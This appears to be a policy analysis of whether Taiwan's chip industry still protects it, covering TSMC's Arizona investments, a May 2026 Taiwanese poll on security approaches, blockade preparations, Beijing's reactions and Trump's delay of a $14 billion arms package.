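In a November article in *Foreign Affairs*, Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, borrowed Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang's description of AI as a five-layer cake, with energy and chips at the bottom and infrastructure, models and applications above them. Lin argued that the United States needs Taiwan to keep or build an advantage at every layer, Voice of America reported. His argument is convincing for chips and servers, but less so for energy, most of which Taiwan imports, or for models, where American companies lead.

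The Stimson Center is right that AI has made the United States more dependent on Taiwan for now. But the AI boom has also made American leaders more eager to produce chips at home, and TSMC added $100 billion to its planned US investment during the boom. AI may therefore strengthen the protection Taiwan gets from US dependence over the next few years, while also funding the plants that could later weaken it.

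### Chip plants in Arizona

Homare Endo, an emeritus professor at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, thinks the American plants put Taiwan at risk. Endo argues that as the United States relies less on Taiwan's chips, the island will matter less to American strategy, until abandoning it serves American interests. According to SETN's *台積電赴美投資6年增22倍* (2026), Endo sees a strategic link between Trump's chip policy and a Washington think tank's proposal that US forces withdraw to the "second island chain", further out in the Pacific, and stay out of a conflict over Taiwan.

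But the proposal is not government policy, and Trump usually defends his chip policy as a way to win back an industry. The shift will also take years. In July SETN cited experts who said the shield would remain intact until at least 2030. American scholars made a similar point to CNA that month, noting that Taiwan still makes the vast majority of advanced chips. They thought investments on this scale also helped Taiwan manage its relations with the Trump administration. Trump has since attended the groundbreaking for TSMC's fifth American plant, according to Ripple's *台積電美國第5座晶圓廠動土 川普出席*.

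Even if the United States met its target of making 40% of the advanced chips it needs, a war could still cut off most of the other 60%, leaving American companies with a severe shortage. But the armed forces and essential services use only a small share of the total, and in a crisis the government could reserve Arizona's output for them. The United States could therefore secure the chips it needs for its own defence long before its companies could do without Taiwan. Endo's worry would become more serious at that point, because the remaining losses would be mainly commercial.

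### What Taiwanese people think

The Stimson Center says the forceful American campaign to bring chip production home has reduced Taiwanese people's trust in the United States, but polling from 2026 is less clear.

The most relevant poll comes from the Institute for National Defense and Security Research, a government-funded think tank in Taipei. It commissioned the Election Study Center at National Chengchi University to question 1,127 people from 28 to 31 May 2026, about two weeks after Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing. Zhang (2026), in *More in Taiwan favour goodwill to Beijing over defence ties with US*, reports the answers to a question about the most important approach to safeguarding Taiwan's security and peace across the strait:

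| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| "Strengthening self-reliant defence capabilities" | 44.9% |
| "Extending goodwill towards mainland China" | 29.7% |
| "Deepening cooperation with the US" | 11.8% |
| Other, don't know or no response | 13.6% |

People had to pick the most important approach, so the nearly nine in ten who did not pick cooperation with the United States did not necessarily oppose it. Someone who chose self-reliance may well want American weapons too. Still, the gap between the shares who chose goodwill and American cooperation is too wide to be sampling error, and it suggests that few people see the United States as the main guarantee of their safety.

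People also doubted that better relations between Washington and Beijing would ease the pressure on Taiwan. In the same poll, 20.2% thought US-China relations had improved, up from 7.7% in March. But 50.7% expected Chinese military pressure on Taiwan to stay the same after the summit, 28.4% expected it to increase and only 5.9% expected it to ease (Su, 2026, *Public sees no easing in pressure from China*).

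Zhang and Su report no question about chip plants, so the poll cannot show how TSMC's move to Arizona has affected opinion. According to Wu and Lai, the institute's other research found that Taiwanese attitudes to the United States had stayed about the same, which complicates the Stimson Center's claim. In polls over the past five years, about half of the public believed that the United States would send soldiers if China invaded. People may resent American pressure on TSMC without changing their minds about what the US military would do.

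In a Reagan Institute survey published in June, nearly two-thirds of Americans said Taiwan's security was important to US security and prosperity, according to Focus Taiwan's *Two-thirds of Americans say Taiwan's security matters to U.S* (2026). This doesn't mean they would support going to war for Taiwan.

### Holding out under a blockade

Another view is that Taiwan's safety depends less on its chips than on how long it could endure a blockade. Hammond-Chambers, who reads the January agenda alongside the 2025 US National Security Strategy, sees a move from "prosperity toward survivability". He also suggests that joint projects in places such as the Philippines could link the first island chain through shared economic stakes "instead of formal security commitments".

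Recent Chinese activity supports the concern about blockades. Arthur Zhin-Sheng Wang of Taiwan's Central Police University told Wu and Lai that China now practises sealing off the island in more of its exercises. In June, Chinese coast guard ships started patrols in the Pacific east of the island, where outside help would most likely arrive. In early November Joseph Wu, the former foreign minister who now heads Taiwan's National Security Council, said China had recently sent more than 100 vessels into waters near Taiwan and Japan for unannounced drills.

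Blockade preparations such as back-up satellite links are useful whatever Beijing and Washington intend, whereas the silicon shield works only if their leaders value chips as much as Taiwan hopes. The two approaches can also help each other, since the longer Taiwan held out, the more time other governments would have to feel the loss of its chips and decide what to do.

The January agenda is a poor plan for surviving a blockade because it does not appear to include energy, which would be Taiwan's most urgent problem. Satellites, data centres and drone factories all need electricity, and drone makers would also need large stocks of Chinese battery cells and magnets.

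### Beijing's reaction

Beijing objects on principle to official contact between the United States and Taiwan. It claims sovereignty over the island and requires its diplomatic partners to agree not to maintain official relations with Taipei, as the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan and the International Community* (2025) explains. The US government takes no position on Taiwan's sovereignty, but it tries to widen Taiwan's international ties, partly in the belief that broader support could help deter China from using force.

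China objected to the dialogue's second round in 2021, but there is no sign that it responded publicly and specifically to the January round or to Taiwan's endorsement of Pax Silica. Chinese state media attacked the wider grouping only after ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration in November.

Chinese commentators have paid more attention to TSMC. In August, *U.S. pressure threatens Taiwan's chip industry* (2026), a commentary in the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, criticised the American push to make advanced chips in the United States. If Chinese leaders thought Taiwan's chips were deterring them from attacking, they should have welcomed that push. The commentary makes more sense as an attempt to persuade Taiwanese readers, and others, that Washington is exploiting the island.

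Beijing evidently objects more strongly to arms sales than to the dialogue. In September, before Xi's visit to Washington, Beijing was believed to have warned that it would cancel the summit if the United States approved the $14 billion arms package, ChinaTechNews reported. It does not seem to have made a similar threat over the dialogue, and Trump's visit to Beijing went ahead less than four months after the January round.

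### Taiwan's government and opposition

Taiwan's government presents its chip supply as a reason for the United States to arm it. The day after Xi's Washington visit ended, a senior Taiwanese diplomat said that arming Taiwan was in the American national interest, so that it could protect its freedom and supply the world with semiconductors, according to AsiaOne's *Arming Taiwan an important US interest, Taipei official says after Trump-Xi summit* (2026). At a trade show earlier that month, the government portrayed Taiwan as a reliable democratic supplier willing to share the benefits of its industry, AsiaOne's *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure* (2026) reported. Sharing may win Taiwan friends, but it also means helping other countries build up the industry that is supposed to make Taiwan indispensable.

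The two main opposition parties, the Kuomintang (KMT) and the Taiwan People's Party, do not appear to have taken a public position on the January round. Their record on related issues suggests that they support the partnership but distrust the government's handling of it. Both at first promised a quick review of the tariff agreement, and in May they passed a special budget for American arms that was smaller than the government wanted. KMT figures visited Washington in June, while Taiwan's envoy there was pressing for the arms package (Dang, 2026, *Taipei envoy sees US$14 billion arms package moving ahead under Trump*).

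The deeper disagreement is about China. The KMT has long argued that Taiwan also needs dialogue with Beijing to be safe, while the ruling Democratic Progressive Party puts more weight on deterrence and foreign partners. Zhang reports that the parties' supporters differed clearly in the May poll. In the KMT's view, closer technology ties with the United States could be worthwhile but still not address the main source of danger.

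### "Vital partner" and the arms decisions

American praise for Taiwan's economy is easy to confuse with American defence policy because officials use words such as "partner" and "security" for both. The table lists them separately.

| Statement or decision | Position in early December 2026 | US defence commitment |
|---|---|---|
| "Vital partner" note, January 2026 | Economic statement only | None |
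| Taiwan Relations Act, 1979 | In force | To help Taiwan defend itself, mainly through arms sales |
| $11 billion arms package, December 2025 | In progress | To supply the weapons sold |
| $14 billion arms package | Awaiting Trump's approval | None yet |
| Use of US forces | Deliberately ambiguous | None |

The $14 billion arms package is the best test of whether security decisions have matched the praise. It includes missiles, anti-drone weapons and air defence systems, and would be the largest American arms sale to Taiwan. Congress approved it in January, the same month as the sixth round, but the White House has held it up, according to ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026).

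Trump has repeatedly put off a decision on the arms sale. At a summit in Beijing in May, Xi told Trump that mishandling Taiwan would put relations "in great jeopardy". Trump said afterwards that he was undecided about the sale (Blanchard and Lee, 2026, *Taiwan says it has not been told by US of arms sales*). In June he told reporters, "We're looking at that", and said he would "always talk to" President Lai (Taipei Times, 2026, *Washington still considering arms sale, Trump says*). He has also said the package could be a "negotiating chip" with Beijing.

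After the Washington summit in September, Trump said that he and Xi had discussed Taiwan but not spent much time on it. IANS's *Taiwan presses Trump on $14 billion arms deal* (2026) reported that Taiwan's envoy, Alexander Yui, took some comfort that neither side's published results mentioned the island. But Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026) quoted analysts who thought Washington might delay the arms sale further because the two leaders were due to meet twice more that year.

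Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the United States "should do the right thing" on Taiwan. ABC News translated Xinhua's account slightly differently, as "must keep doing the right thing". If "keep" is right, Xi may have been fairly satisfied with American policy, including the delay to the arms package.

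Xinhua also reported that Trump said the United States "does not support" Taiwan independence. Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026) distinguishes this phrase from the stronger "opposes". American officials have used the weaker phrase for decades, so repeating it was not a new concession, though Trump said it in China while withholding weapons from Taiwan.

Other American decisions have been more favourable to Taipei. It received its first two long-delayed F-16V fighter jets in October and three more in November. In the summer AIT published a photograph of joint patrols by the American and Taiwanese coast guards, which Wu and Lai describe as a rare acknowledgement of direct cooperation. David Perdue, the US ambassador to China, said after the September summit that Trump had not changed Taiwan policy, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Taipei official*.

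Some of the delay in arming Taiwan has nothing to do with Beijing. Taiwan's backlog of American arms orders is worth almost $30 billion, and some of the delays began before Trump returned to office. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese defence expert, blames limited production, since the US military has been using some of the same missiles in the war with Iran. But a missile shortage explains late deliveries better than it explains why Trump hasn't approved the sale, because he could approve it now and have Taiwan wait for delivery.

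Technology ties have not been enough to secure that approval. Taiwan's government endorsed Pax Silica and promised large investments in January, and TSMC announced its extra $100 billion for Arizona in July, but Trump had still not approved the package in early December. Taiwan might have fared worse without those ties. Trump could, for example, have cancelled the sale in exchange for a trade deal with China. On 5 December Trump said Xi would attend the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). If the analysts are right about his reasons for waiting, Trump is unlikely to approve the package before the two leaders meet there.
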